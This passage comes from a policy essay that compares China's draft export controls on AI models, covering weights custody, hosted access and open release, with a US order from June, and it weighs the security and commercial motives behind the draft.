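The ranking test is harder to predict. K3's July win would presumably have put it in the top ten then, but American companies released several stronger models in the autumn, and rankings differ. K3 could therefore pass the test in July and fail it in December without any change by Moonshot. Similarly, a strong open model from anywhere would have raised the Diffusion Rule's limit.

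Meeting one test is enough to make K3 restricted, and the licence requirements then depend on how Moonshot exports it. A German company could use K3 over the internet without permission. If Moonshot ran K3 in its own cloud in Frankfurt, it would get an automatic licence. It would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished version on the German company's servers. If K3's weights are already public, the German company can download them and the draft does not apply. The ordinary licence would then matter mainly for what Moonshot has not published, such as its training methods and versions tuned for particular customers.

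### Custody and use

Beijing's draft would control who holds a copy of the model. Washington's June order tried to control who used it.

| | China's October draft | Washington's June order |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses the model over the internet | No licence | Licence |
| The developer installs a copy on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Licence |
| A foreign employee works with the weights at head office | Apparently no licence, since nothing leaves the country | Licence |
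| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Not covered; export rules exclude published software |

Beijing's approach is much easier to comply with. A developer knows when it is about to hand over its weights or sell itself to Meta, and such deals are rare, whereas Anthropic could not tell which of its millions of users were foreign. The draft also preserves most of the revenue, because a Chinese company can keep selling its models' answers worldwide. Except for publication, the transfers that nobody can reverse face the strictest controls.

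Its weakness is that hosted access still allows misuse and copying. A foreign hacker can use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, limited only by the safeguards the company has chosen to build. A foreign laboratory can also train its own model on the answers, as Anthropic accused several Chinese laboratories of doing with Claude. Washington's order would have dealt with foreign misuse more directly, but it would have cut off everyone.

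### Preventing misuse or protecting a lead

The commerce ministry says it aims to keep AI under human control and prevent misuse. In the CCTV News interview, its spokesperson warned that malicious-code technology could threaten everyone's security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. Parts of the list fit this aim well. The draft would ban exporting malicious-code tools, as well as techniques for genetically modifying dangerous microbes or strengthening them by repeated selection, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

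Much of the rest fits a commercial aim better. The same draft would ban exports of the technology for making perovskite solar panels, a promising new type in which Chinese companies lead. The ministry justifies the solar controls by pointing to military and space uses, but the technology would be of little use to terrorists. For AI, a top-ten ranking measures how a model compares with its competitors, whereas the danger of misuse depends on what the model can do. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, even though an outdated model can still write malicious code.

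Chinese commentators say much of this openly. Cui Fan, who in 2020 had advised ByteDance to reconsider, told Global Times that the catalogue could prevent cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists protecting core technologies alongside national security. The ministry set a precedent in 2025 when it added battery technology to the catalogue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took that as a sign that China was confident it led the world in the field.

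The automatic licence for open-source releases fits neither explanation well. Publishing a model is the worst way to prevent misuse, because the non-state groups that worry the ministry can download it. It is also a poor way to protect a lead, since American laboratories can study everything that is released. The licence makes more sense if Beijing wants the world to build on Chinese models while keeping Chinese companies, their staff and their unpublished methods at home. The ministry's promise of easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, is consistent with that aim.

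A third purpose of the export controls on tools that find software flaws automatically may be to help the Chinese government learn of flaws before others do, whether it means to fix them or use them. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and has restricted sharing unpublished flaws abroad.

American policy has the same mixture of motives. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, which went well beyond preventing particular misuses, and Lutnick wanted Chinese developers addicted to American chips. A commercial motive doesn't make the security concern false, and a ban on exporting tools that write malicious code would be sensible whoever profits from it.

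The ministry's handling of the first seriously dangerous open release would be better evidence of its priorities than anything in the draft. If Moonshot or DeepSeek asked to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos, granting the automatic licence would put market share ahead of the danger officials describe. A refusal would force a company that had built its foreign business on free models to find another way to compete, and hackers would have to wait for another developer to release a comparable model.
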